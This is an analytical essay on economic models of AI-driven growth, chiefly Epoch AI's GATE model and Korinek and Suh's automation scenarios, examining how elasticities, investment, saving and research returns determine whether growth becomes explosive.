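The ceiling formula gives a rough idea of the speed required. Under its assumptions, output grows 1.65 times as fast as the non-automated share shrinks. If AI becomes able to do another 8 percentage points of tasks each year, growth is about 21 per cent when the automated share is 30 per cent, 30 per cent when it is 50 per cent, and 55 per cent when it is 70 per cent. This is close to the pattern Potlogea and Ho report, although the full model also allows for scarce digital workers and growing capital, which affect growth in opposite directions.

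At half that speed, growth at the same three points is about 10, 14 and 25 per cent. The economy has the same σ and passes through the same automated shares, but reaches the explosive threshold later. The faster path requires effective training compute to grow about 3.4-fold a year, so the growth rates depend heavily on how much the planner invests.

### The 25 trillion dollar investment

The planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output. This is nearly as much as the world saves for all purposes, which is about 27 per cent of output. Potlogea and Ho compare the planner's investment with commitments such as OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data-centre project.

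Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that value, so spending tens of trillions of dollars to bring full automation forward can make sense. The planner also has perfect foresight. Unlike any real investor, it knows from the first day that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and how much computing power this will take.

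The planner in GATE invests in AI because the returns are high, rather than because it is very patient. It discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and gives less weight to extra consumption by people who are already rich. With the default settings, a planner who expects consumption per person to grow by 20 per cent a year would want a return of about 34 per cent on the last dollar invested. AI investment in the model is profitable enough to meet that requirement.

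Potlogea and Ho treat the gap between simulated and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation seems more convincing. In its launch announcement for *GATE*, Epoch AI cites the model's initial investment of 20 per cent of output as an example of an unrealistic prediction. It attributes the figure to the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment.

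### No robots and no general technical progress

GATE ranks tasks only by how much computing power they require. Fitting a kitchen is on the same scale as writing a contract, and once AI is capable enough, it needs only chips to do either. Ordinary capital makes all labour more productive, but no task specifically requires robots. *GATE* acknowledges that the distinction between physical and other tasks probably matters a lot, since AI has made slower progress with physical work. Epoch AI left it out partly because there are no good measurements of the value of physical tasks or the productivity of robots.

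This assumption affects both growth and investment. If many tasks also needed robots, the world would have to build robot factories before the automated share could rise in practice. The planner would then have less reason to buy so many chips at the start.

Leaving out general technical progress has the opposite effect. Productivity, A, never changes, so without further automation, growth would eventually settle at the rate of population growth, 0.25 per cent a year. All the rapid growth comes from more labour and capital. AI in the model does not invent new technologies such as better batteries or drugs, and it speeds up research on chips and software only indirectly, by making the economy richer.

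Epoch AI made this choice because growth would often accelerate without limit if AI also improved general productivity. Future consumption would then become infinite, which the method for finding the planner's best choices can't handle. In the model as it stands, growth levels off after full automation. The planner also stops training AI at that point, because no tasks are left to automate. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the model probably gives poor predictions from about then on.

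### Three attempts to slow the model down

Because the default results were too extreme, Epoch AI added three optional features. Potlogea and Ho ran a simulation with all of them switched on:

- A research wedge of 10 stands for benefits that spill over to other firms. The planner counts only a tenth of each dollar of research spending when estimating what it will achieve.
- Under investor uncertainty, the planner starts with a 50 per cent belief that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks and a 50 per cent belief that it can reach all of them.
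- Without labour reallocation, everyone stays in their original task, even after AI can do it.

When 40 per cent of tasks are automated, growth is 12 per cent a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the acceleration is robust.

The test is weaker than it sounds, because research spending has such small returns in the model that counting each dollar as ten cents slows the expected efficiency gains by only about 28 per cent. The wedge also does not apply to spending on chips. Potlogea and Ho report that it barely changes investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty has a larger effect, but even with both changes, AI investment is still around 15 per cent of world output.

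The simulated economy can always automate every task eventually, and the planner becomes certain of this as soon as the automated share passes 30 per cent. This is before the share reaches 40 per cent, where growth is 12 per cent. The economy might develop much more slowly if investors remained unsure about full automation until 80 or 90 per cent of tasks were automated.

The lack of reallocation probably accounts for most of the reduction in growth. In the rough calculation with 8 percentage points of automation a year, growth at 40 per cent automation falls from about 25 per cent to 14 per cent if people cannot change tasks. *GATE* predicts that reallocation would have only a modest effect on the overall path of growth, but the effect at a given automated share is large.

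Potlogea and Ho kept these features optional because they worried that adding one bottleneck after another would predetermine the model's answer. That concern is reasonable, but the default model overstates investment so badly that it is hardly a neutral starting point either.

### Stricter values of ρ

Potlogea and Ho say that even much stricter bottlenecks typically fail to prevent a large acceleration within the first five years. They give no growth rates for these cases. The rough formula can fill the gap to some extent if AI again becomes able to do another 8 percentage points of tasks each year, digital workers are plentiful and capital has not yet grown:

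| ρ | σ | Growth at 30% automated, people move | Growth at 70% automated, people move | Growth at 30% automated, people stay | Growth at 70% automated, people stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 21% | 55% | 12% | 31% |
| −2 | 0.33 | 12% | 30% | 4% | 9% |
| −5 | 0.17 | 9% | 23% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

If people can move freely between tasks, growth in GATE is about three times today's rate when 30 per cent of tasks are automated. This is true even at ρ = −5, the available setting that makes it hardest to substitute one task for another.

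If people stay in their old tasks and ρ is strongly negative, growth barely accelerates until only the last few tasks remain. At ρ = −5, growth does not reach 20 per cent until about 95 per cent of tasks are automated. The simulation with all three optional features kept ρ at −0.65, so it did not test this combination. The table also holds the pace of automation fixed, but a planner who expected so little from partial automation might invest differently.

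The value of ρ matters most if automation stops partway. Epoch AI says the simulated path up to that point looks similar as long as AI can do a large enough share of tasks. If automation stopped at 80 per cent of tasks and people moved freely between tasks, the default ρ would let output rise to about 60 times its level without automation once capital had caught up, enough for about fifteen years of 30 per cent growth. With ρ at −5, output could rise only about sevenfold, enough for seven or eight years at that rate.

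Users can't easily settle the matter by trying extreme values of ρ. *GATE* warns that very high or low values can make the solution numerically unstable, so the results are least reliable where the bottlenecks are strongest.

According to Epoch AI, the settings that matter most are the computing power needed for full automation, the FLOP gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. This list, which does not include ρ, is based on experience with the model, and Epoch AI says in the documentation that it will do a proper sensitivity analysis later. The list makes sense if people can change tasks and AI can eventually do all of them, because the computing settings then determine how quickly the bottlenecks disappear.

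*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) nonetheless adopts GATE's elasticity of 0.61 as its baseline, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The paper applies it to substitution between research tasks, which may differ from substitution between all the tasks in the world economy.

### The reviews and the replies

Epoch AI asked two people from different fields to review the model. In the first published review, the economist Ben Golub calls it an impressive achievement and recommends publication. Golub particularly likes the distinction between software, which improves every chip, and hardware, which improves only new ones, and praises the model for taking human bottlenecks seriously.

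Golub's main substantive objection is that the model holds ρ constant. AI might at first complement experienced staff by doing routine work that makes them more productive, then become a substitute once it is good enough to manage or replace them. Golub thinks the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or differed greatly between parts of the economy. The direction of the error is unclear, because bottlenecks would weaken if ρ rose towards zero and strengthen if it fell.

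A related problem is that GATE has a fixed list of tasks. AI may create new work for people. Golub's example is taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. If new tasks that only people could do kept appearing, the automated share of tasks would rise more slowly than the model predicts and might never reach 100 per cent.

Golub also dislikes the idea of accumulating labour, because an instance of an AI model runs only while someone needs it. Algorithms and chips accumulate instead. This is mostly a matter of description, since the growth rates would be the same either way, but Golub's version makes it clearer that the supply of digital workers depends on physical investment.

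Golub would like to see how taxes and subsidies change the planner's path. The research wedge reflects the assumption that firms do too little research because others share the benefits. Golub points out that AI research may also harm others, for instance through weapons or political instability, so it isn't obvious that more of it would be better for society.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose review Epoch AI also published, thinks the model is far too conservative. Even its 95th percentile scenario is much less aggressive than the takeoff Greenblatt considers most likely. GATE effectively leaves out AI that works faster or better than any person, and Greenblatt calls this kind of assumption fatal. Very capable AI might speed up research directly, or find ways to build chip factories much faster. A higher σ would not represent either possibility, because digital workers in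 the model only do more of what people already do.

Other critics think the model leaves out too many obstacles. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that it ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions. A reader's comment on the post adds that GATE excludes one kind of Baumol effect by construction. The model has bottlenecks between tasks but only one final product, so spending can't shift from goods that AI makes cheap towards services that remain expensive. *GATE* lists complementarity between products as something to add in a future version, and says it could make Baumol effects more severe.

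Potlogea and Ho reply to both sides. They accept that the model omits robotics bottlenecks, delays in technology spreading through the economy and firms with market power, all of which could slow growth. They also accept that it omits general productivity growth. The model can't produce a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without needing more chips or a much larger economy. Software efficiency can rise by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole simulated economy grows by more than 1,000 per cent.

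They argue for moderate confidence because there are serious omissions in both directions. They think it would be a mistake to put the chance of 30 per cent growth this century below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. They see confident scepticism as the dominant view among economists and find it especially hard to justify, because a fairly standard growth model so often produces a large acceleration.

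The argument against extreme confidence is sound, but it doesn't depend on the simulations. GATE's errors do not necessarily cancel out just because critics object to it from both sides. Adding robots to the model could delay automation by decades or by only a few years, and adding AI-driven research could double the growth rate or multiply it many times. GATE models neither effect, so it can't be used to compare them.

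## Why do Korinek and Suh's scenarios give 2 per cent growth in one case and 18 per cent in another?

In GATE, a planner decides how much to spend on AI, and automation speeds up or slows down accordingly. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines become able to do harder tasks at a steady pace regardless of investment, and households decide only how much of their income to save. This makes the model simple enough to work out both headline growth rates by hand, using two formulas that have no inputs in common.

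### Tasks in order of complexity

Korinek and Suh divide work into tasks much smaller than those in occupational databases. Teaching economics, for instance, includes preparing slides, working out what a student's question means and reading the expressions on students' faces. Korinek and Suh rank the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs for each one. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, called the frontier of automation, and none above it. The frontier rises exponentially, as computing power has.

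New occupations do not lengthen this list of tasks. A prompt engineer defines a goal, types, reads and evaluates, all of which people did before generative AI existed. This partly answers Golub's objection to GATE's fixed list of tasks. But a new occupation might consist mostly of tasks that machines still can't do, and those tasks would then matter more to total output even though none of them was new.

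The automated share depends on how many tasks lie below the frontier, and Korinek and Suh consider two possibilities for task complexity. It may have no upper limit, which they model with a Pareto distribution whose long tail always leaves some tasks beyond the frontier. Or it may have a maximum, because the human brain can perform only so much computation, and machines can do every task once the frontier passes that maximum.

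With a Pareto distribution, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In the business-as-usual scenario, that fraction is 1 per cent. The computing power used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. If the frontier moves that fast, a tenfold increase in computing power would automate only about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks, which implies a very thick tail. In GATE, a tenfold increase automates about 15 per cent of all tasks once further automation has begun.

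### Four automation paths

| Scenario | Complexity of tasks | What happens to the non-automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unbounded | Falls by 1 per cent of itself each year and never reaches zero |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded | Falls by about 2 percentage points a year and reaches zero after 20 years |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | Falls by about 8 percentage points a year and reaches zero after 5 years |
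| Bout of automation | Mixture | Falls rapidly at first, then by about 1 per cent of itself each year |

The dates for full automation come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, put the probability of each of the first three scenarios above 10 per cent.

The five-year path to full automation looks too fast for physical work. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects that robots able to do any human task will probably take longer than five years. Korinek and Suh's main model focuses on cognitive tasks, but its growth rate under full automation requires machines to do all tasks, physical ones included.

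All four simulations use the same settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ | 0.5 |
| Productivity, A | 0.5 |
| Discount rate | 0.04 |
| Depreciation rate | 0.1 |
| Risk aversion | 2 |
| Labour | 1 |
| Initial automated share | 0.608 |
| Initial capital stock | 4.6 |

Korinek and Suh describe the first five values as standard. They chose the initial automated share and capital stock so that labour would start with 66 per cent of income. The automated share of 0.608 therefore comes from matching that income share rather than from measuring how much work machines do now, and it is far above GATE's 10 per cent.

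There is little evidence for the value of σ. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) also use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which they trace to an estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations, but they note that other estimates are above 1. Small tasks such as reading a student's face and preparing a slide may be much harder to substitute for one another than occupations are, so 0.5 could easily be too high for them.

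These settings date from March 2024. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued its edition the same month and lists no later revision, so that edition is not a newer calibration. Its abstract gives slow enough automation as the condition for wages to rise forever, whereas the other version gives a thick enough tail. The two conditions are equivalent here because the fraction of tasks automated each year depends on the speed of the frontier multiplied by a measure of how thin the tail is.

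### When labour stops being scarce

The automation condition from the first section compares capital per worker with the ratio of automated to non-automated tasks. The economy is in the labour-scarce region when the condition holds and in the interchangeable region when it fails. In the interchangeable region, an extra worker adds exactly as much output as an extra unit of capital.

At the start, that ratio is 1.55 and capital per worker is 4.6, so labour is scarce. In the model, a unit of labour earns about 1.40 a year and a unit of capital about 0.16. The gap between them narrows as automation spreads the same machines over more tasks. If the capital stock never grew, the economy would cross the boundary when machines could do 82 per cent of tasks, and labour and capital would then both earn 0.5, the value of A.

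Wages therefore fall by almost two-thirds, and the return on capital more than triples. The higher return makes growth take off because households gain much more by saving. In the aggressive scenario, the economy crosses the boundary after about three years, when machines can do roughly 84 per cent of tasks. In the baseline scenario, the economy also crosses it before automation is complete.

Automation adds little to output unless the capital stock also grows. With the initial capital stock, making every task automatable would raise output by only 31 per cent, because the existing machines would have to do all the newly automated work. Korinek and Suh use this fixed-capital case as a lower bound on output. For the upper bound, they assume that the capital stock adjusts instantly until its return falls to 14 per cent, the sum of the discount and depreciation rates. When machines can do 90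 per cent of tasks, output is 1.3 times its initial level at the lower bound and about 12 times at the upper bound.

The simulations may still let output rise too quickly, because they allow existing capital to switch to newly automated tasks at once, as if a warehouse could immediately become a data centre. Korinek and Suh consider this problem in an extension where each type of capital suits only one type of task. If many tasks suddenly become automatable, people keep doing them until firms have built the right machines. The delay would matter most in the aggressive and bout scenarios.

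### Where the 2 per cent comes from

In the business-as-usual scenario, labour stays scarce and the remaining human tasks limit growth. The formula m/(1 − σ) gives a growth rate of 0.01/(1 − 0.5), or 2 per cent.

The first section's production function for a σ of 0.5 shows why this holds even when capital is limited:

Y = A / [(1 − f)²/K + f²/L].

The non-automated share f falls by 1 per cent a year, so f², and with it the scarcity of people, falls by 2 per cent a year. If capital grows by 2 per cent a year, the scarcity of machines falls at the same rate once f is small. The whole bracket then shrinks by 2 per cent a year, so output grows by 2 per cent a year.

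Saving more would raise output but would not change this rate in the long run. Extra machines would reduce the first term in the bracket, but the second would still fall by only 2 per cent a year.

Under business as usual, growth stays at 2 per cent even as the automated share approaches 100 per cent. The capital stock grows as fast as f² shrinks, so the few remaining human tasks limit growth as much as before. One of the paper's lemmas appears to contradict this result, because it implies that growth approaches 18 per cent whenever the automated share approaches 100 per cent. The lemma treats the human tasks as negligible once there are very few of them. A later proposition accounts for the growth in capital and gives 2 per cent.

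### Where the 18 per cent comes from

Under full automation, the growth rate depends only on how fast households build up capital, so the 18 per cent comes from their decisions about saving.

Each unit of capital produces A, or 0.5 units of output a year, and loses 0.1 to wear. The net return is 40 per cent a year. Households are impatient and discount the future by 4 per cent, which leaves 36 per cent as the reward for waiting. They also value extra consumption less as they get richer. With risk aversion at 2, each 1 per cent rise in consumption makes a further unit worth 2 per cent less. Households keep shifting consumption into the future until its value falls by 36 per cent a year, and that happens when consumption grows by 18 per cent:

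(A − discount rate − depreciation rate) / risk aversion = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 0.18.

Capital and output eventually grow at the same rate.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, does not appear in this formula because, with no task reserved for people, the economy spreads its machines evenly across tasks, and the CES average of equal amounts is the same for any σ. This is also true in the interchangeable region before automation is complete. Even if tasks are very strong complements, the economy can avoid a bottleneck by doing the same amount of each.

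Korinek explains the change by the scarce input, which was land before the Industrial Revolution and has been labour since. After AGI, machines can replace labour, so the economy can expand all its main inputs by investing.

Saving and the tasks left to humans each set a limit on growth, and long-run growth equals the lower of the two. When σ is 0.5, the limits are equal if machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Automating faster than that does not raise long-run growth.

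In the baseline AGI scenario, machines take over 5 per cent of the remaining tasks in the first year and pass the 9 per cent rate after about nine years. In the aggressive scenario, they start at 20 per cent. Both economies end up growing by 18 per cent a year, so the date of full automation affects when growth takes off but not the rate it reaches.

Even if a government limited automation to 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, growth would still approach 18 per cent. Korinek and Suh find that this policy maximises long-run wage growth. However, output would keep falling further behind what full automation would allow, until almost all of the potential output was lost.

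In the bout scenario, consumption grows by 18 per cent a year only while labour and capital are interchangeable. By about year 9, households have built enough machines to make labour scarce again. Machines then take over the long tail of tasks at only 1 per cent a year, so by the first formula long-run growth falls back to 2 per cent. The initial burst raises the level of output, potentially by a huge amount, but not its long-run growth rate. If the tail contained a tenth of all tasks, the ceiling on output would be about 15 times as high as at the start.

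### Which settings change the result

Changing the settings one at a time in the two formulas gives these long-run growth rates:

| Change | Business as usual | Full automation | Share of output saved under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 18% | 56% |
| σ = 0.2 | 1.25% | 18% | 56% |
| σ = 0.8 | 5% | 18% | 56% |
| A = 0.3 | 2% | 8% | 60% |
| A = 0.74 | 2% | 30% | 54% |
| Risk aversion = 1.2 | 2% | 30% | 80% |
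| Risk aversion = 3 | 2% | 12% | 44% |
| Depreciation rate = 0.05 | 2% | 20.5% | 51% |
| Discount rate = 0.01 | 2% | 19.5% | 59% |

The growth rates here are continuous, so 18 per cent compounds to nearly 20 per cent over a full year, and 30 per cent compounds to 35 per cent. The threshold for explosive growth, 30 per cent a year, corresponds to a continuous rate of 26 per cent, which requires an A of about 0.66 or risk aversion of about 1.4. Korinek and Suh's settings give 18 per cent under full automation, which is very fast but below the threshold.

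The result is most sensitive to A, which measures how quickly capital produces output equal to its own value. This takes two years if A is 0.5, more than three years if it is 0.3, and about sixteen months if it is 0.74. While labour is scarce, A affects the level of output but not its long-run growth, so a model of the past century doesn't need a very accurate value. Under full automation, A strongly affects long-run growth, and a value that is standard for today's mix of buildings and equipment may be wrong for AI and robots.

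The settings also imply that machines are already cheap. One unit of capital can do the work of one unit of labour on any automated task, and it costs about eight and a half months of that labour's initial pay. This price never changes and is the same for simple and complex tasks, so complexity affects only when machines become able to do a task. In GATE, by contrast, digital workers cost more for harder tasks and get cheaper over time.

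The jump from 2 to 18 per cent growth depends as much on households saving more as on the technology. For output to grow by 18 per cent a year, households have to save 56 per cent of it, about twice the 27 per cent that the world saves now. If they still saved 27 per cent, capital would grow by 0.27 × 0.5 − 0.1, or only 3.5 per cent a year, even with every task automated. People might well save much more if they could earn a net 40 per cent on their money. But a risk aversion of 1.2 gives explosive growth only because households then save 80 per cent of output indefinitely, which is hard to believe.

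Korinek lists several reasons why the economy might move more slowly than the technology allows, including regulation, slow-moving organisations and chip shortages. A chip shortage would directly slow the growth of capital. The model has no such limit, because households can turn any amount of output into machines at a constant price.

### A fixed input ends growth

Land, minerals and solar energy cannot be accumulated. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input of this kind with a 10 per cent share of production. Each new machine then has less of the fixed input to work with, so the return on capital gradually falls. When the return reaches 14 per cent, households stop adding to the capital stock. Growth then ends, because general productivity is constant in this version.

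With a fixed input, the economy ends up in the region where labour and capital are interchangeable even under business as usual, when some human tasks always remain. This is because households eventually stop accumulating capital while automation continues. Without a fixed input, capital can grow fast enough to keep labour scarce.

The amount of growth before it stops depends on the quantity of the fixed input, which is not among the common settings. If that quantity is 1, like labour, and machines can do every task, the paper's formulas imply that consumption would initially grow by about 12 per cent a year instead of 18. Growth would fall to 7 per cent once capital was about a hundred times labour, and to 4 per cent at a thousand times. It would stop only after output had risen roughly 10,000-fold. A fixed input with a modest share therefore prevents explosive growth in this model but still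 allows a very large rise in output.

Korinek and Suh's own simulation of business as usual with a fixed input gives a much gloomier result, with wages peaking after about 10 years and labour losing its scarcity after 25. This timing is hard to reconcile with the main settings. Under those settings, machines could do about 70 per cent of tasks by year 25, and labour would still be scarce unless the capital stock had fallen to half its initial level. That could happen only if the fixed input were extremely scarce from the start.

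### Automated research makes growth accelerate

So far A has been constant. Korinek and Suh also let A rise through research, which consists of tasks that machines can gradually take over. Growth may then accelerate until output becomes infinite at a finite date.

They derive the condition for this with σ equal to 1 in both production and research. The proof, which comes from the survey by Trammell and Korinek, also assumes that households save a constant fraction of output and that capital does not wear out. Let a be the automated share of production, b the automated share of research, and φ the parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Output diverges if

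b/(1 − a) > 1 − φ.

This is the same inequality as Davidson's, so when φ is −2, his threshold of three-quarters applies to the automated shares in both production and research.

The initial automated share of 0.608 should not go into this formula, because when σ is 1 the automated share is also capital's share of income, and 0.608 would leave labour with only 39 per cent of income instead of 66. Using capital's 34 per cent share for both a and b makes the left side about 0.52, so growth accelerates only if φ is above about 0.48. Davidson's estimates of φ for computer hardware and software are above that level, but his estimate for technology in general is far below it.

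When σ is below 1 in production, bottlenecks weaken the effect of partial automation. Full automation removes these bottlenecks because a is then 1 whatever the value of σ. The left side of the inequality becomes infinite, so any amount of automated research satisfies the inequality, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Under the AGI scenarios, growth would therefore keep rising past 18 per cent. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, which uses a CES production function, output diverges shortly after year 10.

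Output cannot be infinite, and Korinek and Suh expect fixed inputs eventually to limit both production and research. But they do not combine the two extensions in one model, so there is no way to tell how high growth would go before it slowed.

Two later papers that Korinek co-wrote give very different impressions of how soon automated research could matter. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, allow advances in one field of research to help others. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. In the other paper, Korinek and colleagues find that automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, even in a scenario where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

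Part of the difference is that Korinek and colleagues assume AI can't do physical tasks, which hold research back. They also leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so they regard their estimate as a likely lower bound. Growth in their extreme scenario still reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030, almost entirely because AI takes over work in the production of goods and services. This is close to Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent, but it comes from a rapid rise in the automated share over a few years. The 18 per cent is a rate that an economy with no human bottleneck could sustain indefinitely.

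## What do the reviews of the explosive growth argument assume?

Korinek and Suh's two growth rates are special cases of more general results in Trammell and Korinek's survey. The survey covers each range of the elasticity of substitution (σ), for both goods production and research, but gives no probabilities. Erdil and Besiroglu give probabilities and also quantify three arguments for explosive growth, only one of which depends on how well tasks can replace one another.

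### Below, at and above σ = 1

Trammell and Korinek consider an economy with two inputs, capital and labour. Saving can expand the capital stock at some maximum rate, and technology makes each worker more productive at another rate. They show that long-run growth equals the lower of the two rates if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below 1, and the higher if σ is above 1.

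With the values from the first section, a saving rate of 0.25 and an output of 0.5 per unit of capital, machines can multiply by 12.5 per cent a year. Suppose workers become 2 per cent more productive each year. An economy with σ a little below 1 then ends up growing by 2 per cent, and one with σ a little above 1 by 12.5 per cent, although nothing else about them differs. (If σ is very close to 1, getting there could take a very long time.)

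For research, the outcome also depends on research returns, the percentage by which technology eventually advances when research effort rises by 1 per cent.

| What machines can do | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed part of goods production | Output rises once | Long-run growth rises if machines keep improving | Saving alone sustains growth, which accelerates if machines keep improving |
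| A constant fraction of the remaining goods tasks each year | Steady growth | Growth accelerates if machines keep improving | Growth accelerates if machines keep improving |
| All goods production | Growth at the rate machines can multiply, accelerating if they improve | The same | The same |
| A fixed part of research only | Technology rises once | Long-run growth rises, and accelerates if returns are high enough | Growth accelerates if returns exceed 1 |
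| All research, but not goods | Growth accelerates if returns exceed 1 | The same | The same |
| All goods production and all research | Output becomes infinite at a finite date | The same | The same |

The value of σ affects every row about partial automation but no row about full automation. It therefore matters little to a forecaster who expects machines to do everything soon, except for what it implies about the transition.

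Growth also depends on which goods machines can make. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Mookherjee and Ray in which robots can replace people in ordinary production, but people remain essential for building robots. Output then rises to a higher ceiling and stops growing, unless a robot working in a robot factory can produce more than one robot. In the opposite case, machines can build machines without people, but consumer goods still need them. If σ is 1 in consumer goods and the capital share is a third, consumption grows a third as fast as the machine stock, or about 4 per cent a year in the example above.

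### Why steady automation can give steady growth

Growth and capital's share of income stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, although automation continued. Zeira's model could not explain this, which is partly why Aghion and colleagues treat tasks as complements.

When σ is below 1, automation has the same effect as making labour more productive and capital less so. If machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, the same workers work on half as many tasks, which are the scarce ones, while the same machines cover more tasks. At σ = 0.5, halving the non-automated share makes each worker count for four times as much. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, labour's effective supply grows at a constant rate and capital accumulates to match, which produces steady growth as in textbook models.

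Capital's share of income is stable because two forces offset each other. Each newly automated task moves some income from workers to the owners of machines. But as machines become more plentiful, the tasks they already do get cheaper and, through Baumol's cost disease, take a smaller share of spending.

In the long run, capital's share of income equals the ratio of capital to output raised to the power ρ, if general productivity is constant at 1. Suppose ρ is −1, the economy invests 21 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. If the economy automates 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by 2 per cent a year, capital settles at three times output, and capital's share is a third. If it automates 3 per cent a year, growth is 6 per cent and capital's share is just over half. At 8 per cent a year, growth reaches 16 per cent, the most that this rate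 of investment allows, and capital receives all income.

The stable share therefore depends on automation being slow and being the only kind of technical progress. Aghion and colleagues call the second condition a shortcoming, since tractors and computers clearly get better as well as more common. They run a second simulation in which general productivity also rises by 2 per cent a year and machines take over tasks at the pace that keeps capital's share constant. Growth then accelerates, and with half of all tasks automated it would be about 4 per cent if capital kept pace with output.

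A third simulation alternates thirty years of automation with thirty years of none, while general productivity rises by 0.4 per cent a year. Growth and capital's share of income rise and fall, and at one point the economy has a high capital share and slow growth, much like the recent United States. The paper claims only a superficial resemblance. The model could fit many histories because the modeller chooses when automation starts and stops, so the fit is weak evidence that σ is below 1. The simulations do show that past automation is compatible with steady growth, so we can infer little from steady growth so far about what faster automation would do.

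### Automating research alone

In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek are much more confident about automating production than about automating research. They estimate research returns for the whole American economy at about a third, using the study by Bloom and colleagues that is also the basis for Davidson's φ of −2. This is far below the 1 needed for acceleration if goods production still depends on people. Automating research alone would then raise the long-run rate of technical progress from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With population growth of 1 per cent a year, technical progress would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year.

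Other estimates of the returns to research are higher. Ekerdt and Wu think that average researcher ability has fallen as the profession has grown, which would not happen with copies of the best AI model. After correcting for this decline, they estimate returns of about 0.6. Returns may be about 5 in semiconductors and appear to exceed 1 in AI software, although neither estimate accounts for ideas borrowed from other fields.

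There could also be a large temporary effect. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has been doubling about every ten months.

Even if AI fully automated research, two obstacles could keep growth from speeding up for long. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, so ten times as many researchers might not finish much sooner. Firms also pay for research because a new product earns profits until a better one replaces it. If AI made replacements arrive very quickly, firms would lose much of their reason to invest. Trammell and Korinek leave the size of both effects open, and knowing σ would not help determine either.

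### Increasing returns

Erdil and Besiroglu base their first argument on research and goods production together. Write r for research returns and d for the percentage by which output rises when every input that investment can expand rises by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if

r + d > 1.

They use an r of 0.32, again from Bloom and colleagues, so d has to exceed 0.68. If AI can do all human work, d should be close to 1, well above that threshold, because doubling every factory, machine and worker should double output. Today, d is only about 0.4, capital's share of income, because investment can't increase the supply of labour.

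Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is Davidson's inequality with one change. Davidson assumes that land and other fixed inputs limit research as well as production, so growth accelerates only if fixed inputs account for less than a quarter of each. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that research can be bought directly with output, and their condition allows a fixed-input share of up to 32 per cent. The difference hardly matters if Trammell and Korinek are right that natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of production.

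The value of r matters more. If r is 0.6, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate, d would only have to exceed 0.4. Automated research would then be on the edge of accelerating growth even while people still made the goods, if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour in production was 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu support this kind of model by pointing out that it fits the same history of population and growth that Davidson uses. They accept that institutions may explain some of that history. Their conditions, like Davidson's, do not give a date at which growth would pass 30 per cent.

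### The price of an AI worker

The second argument drops technical progress altogether and asks how quickly an economy could build AI workers. Output depends on labour with an exponent of 0.7 and on other capital with an exponent of 0.3. People and AI workers simply add up. Erdil and Besiroglu choose the level of productivity to match the American economy, and find that output grows by at least 30 per cent a year if

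cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests.

The human brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Dividing this by an estimate of the computing that a dollar buys gives a cost of about $15,000 per worker. At that cost, the condition requires a savings rate of about 20 per cent, which is ordinary for a Western country and low for East Asia.

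The $15,000 seems too low for the purpose. The calculation behind it counts $30,000 for a chip and another $30,000 for its electricity over three years. At the assumed rate of use, the chip does the work of 1.6 brains, so a worker who lasts three years costs about $37,500, and $15,000 is closer to the cost of one year's work. The mistake doesn't undermine the argument, because Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of hardware prices every two and a half years, which would close the gap in a little over three years.

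Their formula gives the following growth rates if nothing wears out:

| Cost per AI worker | What it represents | Growth at 20% saving | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Hardware ten times cheaper | 151% | 4% |
| $15,000 | The main estimate | 30% | 20% |
| $37,500 | A chip and three years of electricity | 16% | 38% |
| $115,000 | The main estimate plus a $100,000 robot | 7% | 83% |
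| $150,000 | A brain that performs 10^16 operations a second | 6% | 100% |

Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of the calculation but mention that an industrial robot for spot welding costs around $100,000. They think explosive growth looks unlikely at current prices if the higher estimate of the brain's computation is right. But they expect computing to become 10 to 100 times cheaper if sufficiently capable AI takes 10 to 20 years to arrive. AI software might also eventually need less computation than the brain. However, demand from AI could raise computing prices.

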